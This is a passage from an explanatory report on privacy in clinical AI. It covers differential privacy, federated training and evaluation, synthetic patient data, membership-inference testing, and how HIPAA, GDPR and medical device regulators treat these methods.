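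To train a model with differential privacy, a hospital usually caps how far any one patient can move the parameters and then adds random noise. Both steps reduce accuracy. Suriyakumar and colleagues measured the loss in 2021 with records from MIMIC-III. For predicting death in hospital, the AUC of a logistic regression fell from 0.82 without privacy protection to 0.60 with an ε of about 3.5. They also found that large demographic groups had a disproportionate influence on the private models' predictions.

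The cap can hurt small groups more because a model usually makes its biggest errors on patients unlike the majority, and those patients would otherwise change the parameters most. The noise also distorts what the model learns from 50 similar patients more than what it learns from 8,000.

More training data reduces the accuracy lost to differential privacy, which the American College of Radiology notes works best on large datasets. In 2024 Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained a model on over 190,000 chest X-rays from a German hospital, and its average AUC fell only from about 0.90 without differential privacy to 0.87 with it, at an ε of just under 8. They found little sign that privacy protection made the model less fair by age or sex, but some indication that accuracy fell more for difficult diagnoses and subgroups.

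Neither experiment was federated, and federation can make the problem harder if each hospital adds enough noise to protect its own update. *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI*, a master's dissertation (Hoang, 2025), tested this on brain scans from the Alzheimer's volunteers in ADNI, divided among two to four simulated clients. With a fixed amount of noise, the model's errors grew during training at the smaller values of ε. Adjusting the noise during training raised accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points, to as much as 80.4% with two clients. But ε ranged from 100 to 2,000, and even e^100 has 44 digits, so the formal privacy guarantee was practically worthless. Noise at that level may still defeat some real attacks, because the guarantee is calculated for the worst case.

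Few projects use differential privacy. Shi and colleagues found it in only 7 of their 68 cancer-imaging studies. A hospital that hears a project described as "privacy-preserving" should ask which protections it uses and, if it claims differential privacy, what the value of ε is.

### Whether federated learning avoids the law

Training a model on a patient's record is a secondary use even if the record never leaves the hospital. An American hospital still needs one of HIPAA's routes, such as de-identification or a review board's waiver. The centres in the Cancer AI Alliance add federated learning to the older safeguards, training on de-identified data under protocols that review boards have approved. In Europe, the hospitals in Lyon, Munich and Helsinki would each need their own two legal grounds under GDPR.

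Federated learning changes the legal position of the information that leaves the hospital. Neither HIPAA nor GDPR mentions model updates. Under GDPR, an update would be personal data if someone could realistically extract an identifiable patient's information from it, and after *EDPS v SRB* this may depend on who receives the update. The update from one patient in the example above is little more than her record in another form, whereas a masked update from 8,000 patients is probably anonymous to the server. The European Data Protection Board's opinion takes a similar approach to trained models.

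If the model updates are anonymous, GDPR's rules on transfers would not apply to them, and the American university could train with its three European partners without the contractual clauses that some public institutions can't sign. If the updates are personal data, the university would face the same transfer problem in every round of training.

The server's operator may have duties under GDPR even if it holds no records. In a 2018 case about a Facebook page, the Court of Justice held that organisations can be jointly responsible for personal data even if one of them has no access to it. A company that decides with the hospitals what to train, and how, could be jointly responsible in the same way.

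Partners in federated learning also still need contracts that settle who owns the model, who may sell it, and who is responsible if it harms a patient. They also need to decide what happens when a hospital leaves or a patient withdraws consent, because deleting a patient's record doesn't remove its influence from the averaged model. Dhiman (2026), in *HIPAA-Compliant AI Deployment Patterns in Clinical Settings*, suggests that federated learning can reduce the data sharing that business associate agreements must cover, but that the partners must still define accountability for the model. *A Systematic Review of Federated and Cloud Computing Approaches* examined 17 mental health systems and found that most did not specify who was accountable for model updates or who would report a breach.

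Federated learning is also hard to combine with the output checks in secure research environments. One hundred rounds of training would produce one hundred updates from each site, each as hard to check as a finished model. The access bodies of the European Health Data Space would need an automatic test that they trust to check these updates.

### Testing a finished model at several hospitals

In federated evaluation, each hospital runs a finished model on its own patients and returns only the performance scores. This takes one round instead of the hundreds that training takes, and scores reveal far less about patients than model parameters do. Four health systems did a simple form of this when they compared the two versions of Epic's sepsis model.

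MedPerf, an open-source platform from the industry consortium MLCommons, organises tests of clinical AI models across hospitals without pooling their records. A committee defines the task and supplies one program to prepare the records and another to calculate the scores. The model's owner packages the model with the software it needs. Each hospital downloads the programs and the model, runs them on its own computers, and reviews the results before deciding whether to release them.

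*Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) describes how the FeTS organisers used MedPerf for a contest between tumour-outlining programs, which they tested on scans at 32 institutions. The programs did well on average but failed badly on some kinds of case, and a test at two or three university hospitals could easily have missed those failures.

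Hospitals can calculate some overall performance measures exactly without pooling records. If a sepsis model caught 40 of 50 cases at one hospital, 12 of 20 at a second and 3 of 10 at a third, its overall sensitivity is 55/80, or 69%. The overall AUC is harder to calculate because it also depends on comparing patients from different hospitals, which requires sharing individual scores. A hospital deciding whether to buy the model would probably find the separate results more useful than the total, because they show that the model missed seven of ten cases at the third hospital. Counts that small may need the same privacy checks as a table leaving a secure environment.

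Federated testing suits independent evaluation because the tester never needs the records. A university could write the scoring program, and the hospitals could run it without sending patient data to the university or the vendor. The program can also ensure that every hospital counts the same scores. The choice of which scores to count greatly changed the AUC of Epic's first model at Michigan. But if the university chose badly, every hospital would repeat the mistake, and outsiders couldn't examine the charts to find it.

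Vendors would have to supply a version of the model that runs inside a hospital, keep it unchanged during the test and let the tester publish the results. Some vendors will worry that a hospital could copy the model. Encryption and secure hardware reduce that risk, but HIPAA and GDPR don't require vendors to accept it. A chatbot that runs only on its company's servers couldn't be tested this way. Vendors should also get only a few attempts, because a vendor that sees its score after every adjustment can tune the model to the test.

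To take part in a federated test, a hospital needs suitable computers, a legal basis for the test, staff to convert records to the common format, and clinicians to decide which patients had the disease. In the United States, the National Cancer Institute has begun to pay for some of this. It tested the connections of a federated network with three cancer centres in 2025 and is funding four centres in 2026 to train adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters for an existing model (NCI, 2026). A rural hospital without such funding would be missing from federated tests, as it already is from the training data.

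## Synthetic data: building and testing on artificial patients

Federated learning requires hospitals to run outside developers' code on their records. A developer who hasn't found a willing hospital can still start work using synthetic data, meaning records of artificial patients. The term covers three different things.

| Kind | Who or what makes it | Real records needed | Common use |
|---|---|---|---|
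| Rule-based patients | Programmers write rules from guidelines and published statistics | None | Building software, teaching |
| Invented cases and dialogues | Clinicians or language models write them | Usually none | Testing chatbots |
| Patients from a fitted model | A program finds patterns in real records and generates new ones | Yes | Sharing data, trying out analyses, adding training examples |

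### Patients made from written rules

Synthea is an open-source program that generates complete medical histories for artificial patients. It has a module for each condition, based on census figures, clinical guidelines and published research. In the module for childhood ear infections, the chance of infection depends on the child's age. A child who gets an infection sees a doctor and then has some chance of getting an antibiotic or a painkiller. Synthea uses no real patients' records, so its output can't reveal them.

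*The validity of synthetic clinical data* (Chen, Chun and colleagues, 2019) compared the care of 1.2 million synthetic patients, designed to resemble the population of Massachusetts, with public figures for the state.

| Measure | Synthea | Massachusetts |
|---|---|---|
| Screening for colorectal cancer | 63% or 69% (the paper gives both) | 77% |
| Death within 30 days of admission for COPD, a chronic lung disease | 0.7% | 7% |
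| Complications after hip or knee replacement | 0% | 2.9% |
| Blood pressure under control after a diagnosis of hypertension | 0% | 74.5% |

The synthetic patients' ages and sexes were close to the real ones, but their outcomes after treatment were mostly wrong. Synthea follows guidelines, which describe how care should go. The 0.7% death rate for COPD comes from only three deaths among 409 admissions, and a looser definition of a COPD admission raised it to 5.7%. The other two outcomes were still wrong, because no joint replacement in the simulated Massachusetts led to complications and no patient's blood pressure came down.

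Synthea's developers have added conditions since 2019, so these errors may be gone. But a model trained on patients generated from rules can still learn only the rules people wrote. The records are good enough for checking that a program displays allergies correctly, or for teaching students to search a database.

### Invented cases for testing chatbots

Researchers test clinical language models on simulated cases more often than on real patient data. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, has 5,000 invented or staged conversations about health, which anyone can use without a hospital's permission. A group of 262 doctors helped write the criteria for grading the replies.

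Real people, however, may not mention the right symptoms, as invented patients tend to. In 2025 Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios and asked them what was wrong and what to do. Language models that received the scenarios directly named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who consulted the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people who looked for answers however they liked. The study's tests with simulated users didn't predict this failure.

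### Patients sampled from a fitted model

Suppose that of a hospital's 1,000 records, 100 show sepsis, 200 show a high lactate, and 80 show both. The simplest generator counts each column separately and draws each value independently. It gets both totals right, but only 10% × 20% = 2% of its artificial patients, about 20 in 1,000, have both. The artificial data have therefore largely lost the link between lactate and sepsis that a sepsis model needs.

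A Bayesian network preserves selected links between variables. It first sets whether an artificial patient has sepsis, then gives her a high lactate with a probability of 80% if she does and 13.3% (120/900) if she doesn't. This brings the number of patients with both back to about 80. The network can't preserve every link among hundreds of columns, and one that links pregnancy to age but not to sex will generate records of pregnant men.

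A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two neural networks against each other. One generates synthetic records, the other learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. Nobody specifies which links between variables to preserve, so the hospital can find out which ones were kept only by checking the synthetic records.

Comparing the columns, and then pairs of columns, is an easy start. A more demanding check is to train on synthetic patients and test on real ones, which Hyland, Esteban and Rätsch (2017), in *Real-valued (Medical) Time Series Generation with Recurrent Conditional GANs*, proposed:

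1. Split the real patients into a training group and a test group.
2. Fit the generator to the training group only, and generate artificial patients.
3. Train a prediction model on the artificial patients.
4. Test it on the real test group, next to a model trained on the real training group.

"Real-valued (Medical) Time Series Generation with Recurrent Conditional GANs" reported only a minor loss of performance when models trained on synthetic data were tested on real data, including data from 17,000 intensive care patients. On a standard set of handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 99.1% to 97.5%, so the error rate nearly tripled, from 0.9% to 2.5%.

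The reverse test, training on real patients and testing on synthetic ones, is easier to pass. A generator that produced only one textbook sepsis patient would do well, because a model trained on real patients would classify that patient correctly every time.

Synthetic data that works for one purpose may fail for another. In *Synthetic Data*, Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020) fitted generators to samples of 1,000 Texas hospital records and trained models to predict a five-level rating of each patient's risk of death. Accuracy was 72.2% for models trained on real records and 68.0% for those trained on records from a Bayesian network, a drop many developers could accept. But the average accommodation charge was $9,000 to $11,000 in the real samples and $218,000 to $232,000 in the synthetic ones.

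### Where fitted records have helped, and where they fail

Washington University in St. Louis lets its researchers generate synthetic records with MDClone software. They can count the sepsis cases that meet a given definition, or debug a program, before they apply for the real records. WashU Medicine describes two studies of COVID-19 data in which synthetic records reproduced the results from real ones well. Both studies concerned large groups of patients, where a fitted model should do best.

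Artificial images can also help when real ones are scarce. Frid-Adar and colleagues (2018) trained a program to classify liver lesions on CT scans, using a set of 182 lesions. With ordinary adjustments such as rotating the images, its sensitivity was 78.6% and its specificity (the share of negatives correctly identified) was 88.4%. Adding artificial images from a GAN raised these to 85.7% and 92.4%. The gain in sensitivity is about 13 lesions, so the result needs to be repeated on a larger set.

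Image generators can introduce errors that don't occur in tabular data. *De-Identified Medical Datasets and the 2025 Readiness Gap*, a review essay by Bennett, cites work with 20,000 skin-lesion samples in which hair in the original photographs led to distorted images, and some artificial lesions had patterns not found in real lesions.

Rare groups are the most persistent difficulty. If a disease affects 1 patient in 500, a sample of 1,000 has about two cases. A generator can blend them into the majority, which makes the artificial data useless for that disease, or reproduce them so closely that it comes close to publishing two people's records. Generators also struggle to preserve links between events over time, because each extra event multiplies the possible sequences and leaves fewer real patients with each one.

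*Synthetic data, synthetic trust* (Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard, 2025) warns that overusing synthetic data may spread biases and make models work less well across populations. For example, a generator fitted to records from a hospital with few Black patients has no information about what the missing patients' records would have contained.

### The Munich project: artificial structure, real training

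At the Dr. von Hauner Children's Hospital in Munich, artificial records reproduced only the structure of the data. *A Privacy-Preserving Ecosystem for Developing Machine Learning Algorithms Using Patient Data* (Süwer, Mai et al., 2025) describes a 36-hour programming contest in 2024 in which about 30 participants worked on the hospital's challenge. The hospital studies rare childhood diseases and stores its research data as a graph that links each patient to samples, genes, proteins and diagnoses.

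1. The organisers built a simulated graph with the same kinds of links. They took diagnoses and laboratory results from 100 patients in MIMIC-III's public demonstration set and attached genes and proteins at random.
2. The teams wrote models that could read this structure and packaged them for FeatureCloud, a federated learning platform.
3. Hospital staff ran the packages on the real graph, so all the training on real patients took place inside the hospital.
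4. A separate script calculated the scores, and the teams got back only those.

The models themselves weren't good. For telling ill patients from healthy ones, the best entry had an F1 score of 0.67. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value:

F1 = 2 × sensitivity × predictive value / (sensitivity + predictive value)

A program that labeled every patient ill would also score 0.67 if half the test patients were ill, because its sensitivity would be 1 and its predictive value 0.5. The second task was to predict the first letter of a patient's diagnosis code. The best recall (another name for sensitivity) was 0.39, and one of the three entries scored zero.

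Süwer and colleagues blame the short time. Staff also had to start each run by hand, database queries timed out after a minute, and packages built on newer Apple computers wouldn't run on the hospital's servers.

Still, the synthetic data served its purpose of letting outsiders write code that trained models on real records they never saw. The random genes didn't matter because nobody trained the final models on them. Developing code is probably the safest use of synthetic data in clinical AI, since a flaw in the artificial records usually causes a crash that somebody notices rather than a wrong prediction.

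### Why more artificial patients are not more evidence

Suppose a developer has 40 real sepsis cases and the model catches 32 of them, a sensitivity of 80%. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 40) = 0.124,

or about 12 percentage points either way. The developer then fits a generator to the 40 cases, produces 4,000 artificial ones, and finds that the model catches 3,200. Putting 4,000 into the formula gives a margin of 1.2 points.

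The formula assumes that each case is a separate patient drawn from the population, but only 40 are. If those 40 were easier than most and the model would catch only 70% of all sepsis patients, the artificial cases would be too easy as well. The range of 68% to 92%, calculated from the 40 real patients, would include the true figure, but the range of 79% to 81%, which counts artificial cases as patients, would not.

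A developer can legitimately redraw samples of 40 from the real cases many times to see how much the result varies. This estimates the margin of 12 points but doesn't shrink it. Artificial patients can also add knowledge from elsewhere, such as a physiological model of how lactate rises, but the evidence is only as good as that model. Adding artificial cases to the training data, as with the liver scans, is fine as long as the score is based only on real patients.

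### Whether an attacker can find an unusual patient

Stadler and colleagues also tested how well synthetic data based on 1,000 patients resists membership inference. In their experiment, the attacker already has a woman's full record, knows how the hospital generated the data and has 10,000 similar records. The attacker uses these to build practice datasets, some with her record and some without, and trains a program to tell them apart.

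The researchers measured privacy gain, which is 1 minus the attacker's advantage. A gain of 1 means that the synthetic data gives the attacker no help, and 0 means that it protects patients no better than publishing the real records would. For patients picked at random, the gain was close to 1. But the researchers also picked five outliers by hand from the Texas records, such as patients with very large bills or unusually severe illness, and four of these averaged below 0.8. One scored below 0.005 when a GAN generated the data, so the attacker could detect that record almost every time.

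Differential privacy should have prevented this. The strict setting the researchers used (ε = 0.1) should have guaranteed a privacy gain of at least 0.89, but two of the five outliers scored below 0.1. The software had read the highest and lowest value of each column from the real records before adding any protection. If the woman had the largest bill in the hospital, the range of artificial bills would reveal that her record was in the real data.

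The researchers repaired the software by taking the ranges from another year's records. This protected most outliers but made the artificial data much less accurate, and is largely why the average accommodation charge was about twenty times too high. When the ranges came from the real records instead, the Bayesian network's error fell from about $215,000 to $9,000, but three of the five outliers lost most of their protection.

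Parts of this criticism have good answers. Stadler and colleagues' results show that synthetic data sometimes protected patients better than ordinary anonymisation. An anonymisation procedure modelled on NHS England's left three of the five outliers with a privacy gain of 0.3 or less under at least one attack, and the Bayesian network raised the lowest of these gains to at least 0.48 under the same kind of attack. However, another outlier's gain fell from 1 to 0.62. The attacker in these tests also starts out knowing a great deal, and five hand-picked patients can't show what share of a hospital's patients is exposed.

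For *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*, Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025) put such questions to 13 experts. The panel agreed that testers should measure the risk for every record rather than for a preselected "vulnerable" group. That is a fair criticism of Stadler's method but not a very reassuring one, because the panel's reason was that testers may overlook the patients most at risk.

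The panel also questions how much an attacker would learn. In the common example of a dataset of HIV patients, the usual tests draw their targets from people with HIV, so the attacker must already know the diagnosis. An attack that looks alarming in such a test can be nearly useless when the targets come from the whole population. In a simulation based on Ottawa, the data included 1,000 of the city's 2,172 young people with HIV. A guess that someone was in the data would be right 46% of the time for those 2,172 people, but 0.3% of the time for all 322,835 young people in the city.

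Later work has mostly strengthened the case for testing. *Synthetic is all you need* (2023) dropped the assumption that the attacker has similar real records to practise on. *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (2026) describes a competition that extended the attacks to diffusion models, a newer type of generator, and to data spread over several linked tables, as hospital data usually is. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Position*, cite successful attacks on data that had passed the most common check, which measures how closely artificial records resemble real ones. Pilgram's panel advises against using that check on its own. Zhao and colleagues list seven commercial generators and credit only one with a differential privacy guarantee that a buyer can quantify.

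### When synthetic records are anonymous under GDPR

Synthea's patients aren't personal data, because they are generated from published totals and rules. Records from a generator fitted to real patient data are harder to classify. The hospital processes personal data when it fits the generator, so it needs its two legal grounds for that step whether or not the output is personal data. Mitchell and Redrup Hill explain in *Are synthetic health data personal data?* that it is unclear how far the output remains personal data.

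No European rule automatically makes synthetic data anonymous. GDPR's ordinary test of identifiability applies, and after *EDPS v SRB*, whether the data count as anonymous may depend on who receives them. In Britain, the NHS's *Governance considerations for the use of synthetic data* tells research teams to assess the risk of membership inference and similar attacks, and to add safeguards until the risk is "sufficiently remote".

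A hospital has a good argument that its synthetic data is anonymous if it fits the generator to 50,000 ordinary admissions, leaves out unusual values and publishes the results of a serious privacy attack. It probably has no such argument for a synthetic copy of the records of 60 children with a rare disease. American law can be more lenient. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2024 Utah statute as an example of laws that class synthetic data as non-personal if it lacks direct identifiers.

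### Working without ethical review

In September 2025, *Nature* reported that some institutions in the United States, Canada and Italy let researchers use synthetic patient records without approval from an ethics board. Washington University is one of them. Its *MDClone* page calls the records "fully anonymized" and states that researchers need neither IRB nor HIPAA approval. Randi Foraker, a researcher at the university, explained in Healthcare Innovation's *Washington University Informatics Researchers Describe Value of Synthetic Data* that the university doesn't require approval because the records no longer count as data about human subjects.

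With synthetic data, a student can test an idea in an afternoon and drop it if it fails, without taking up a review board's time or opening a real patient's chart. In the United States, the waiver is also a smaller change than it sounds, because research on properly de-identified records often already falls outside the Common Rule.

Critics can answer that anonymity has to be measured, not inferred from a label on the software. WashU Medicine's public explanation is more cautious than the MDClone page, claiming only that the method "substantially reduces the risk" of identification. Besides identification, an ethics board can consider whether a study might stigmatise a group or whether patients would object to its purpose. Pilgram's panel agreed that privacy measurements don't cover harm to people outside the dataset, and that such harm needs a broader ethical framework.

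A reasonable compromise would be for a board to review the generator, its privacy tests and the permitted uses once, and then let routine studies proceed without further review. That would keep most of the speed advantage of synthetic data. It would not suit a study whose results are meant to be used on patients, which needs real records anyway.

### What regulators accept

Regulators accept synthetic data as part of the evidence for a device, but they generally still expect validation on real patients. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA asked companies that use synthetic data to explain comprehensively how they generated it and why it suits the purpose. The FDA didn't forbid synthetic data in testing, but it recommended that test data generally come from sites not used in development, and a generator fitted to the development hospital's records can't supply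 data on another hospital's patients.

*Synthetic data for development of AI as a medical device* (Reich, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) presents the conclusions of a British working group convened by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) and the PHG Foundation, a health policy charity. These conclusions aren't official MHRA guidance. The group accepts several uses for synthetic tabular data: filling gaps in training data, comparing model designs, and trying out rare or extreme cases. It distinguishes four levels of reliance, from adding to an already large real dataset to depending mainly on synthetic data. It says that reliance should generally fall as the device's risk rises, and that in most cases the evidence should not be purely synthetic without a very strong justification. Companies may be able to leave some gaps in the evidence until after launch if they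 then collect real data to fill them.

For device evidence, the group puts fidelity ahead of privacy measures such as differential privacy, and recommends protecting patients by limiting who can use the artificial data. This is a problem for anyone hoping that synthetic data will replace access to records, because a company that follows the advice may end up analysing synthetic patients under access controls much like those for real ones.
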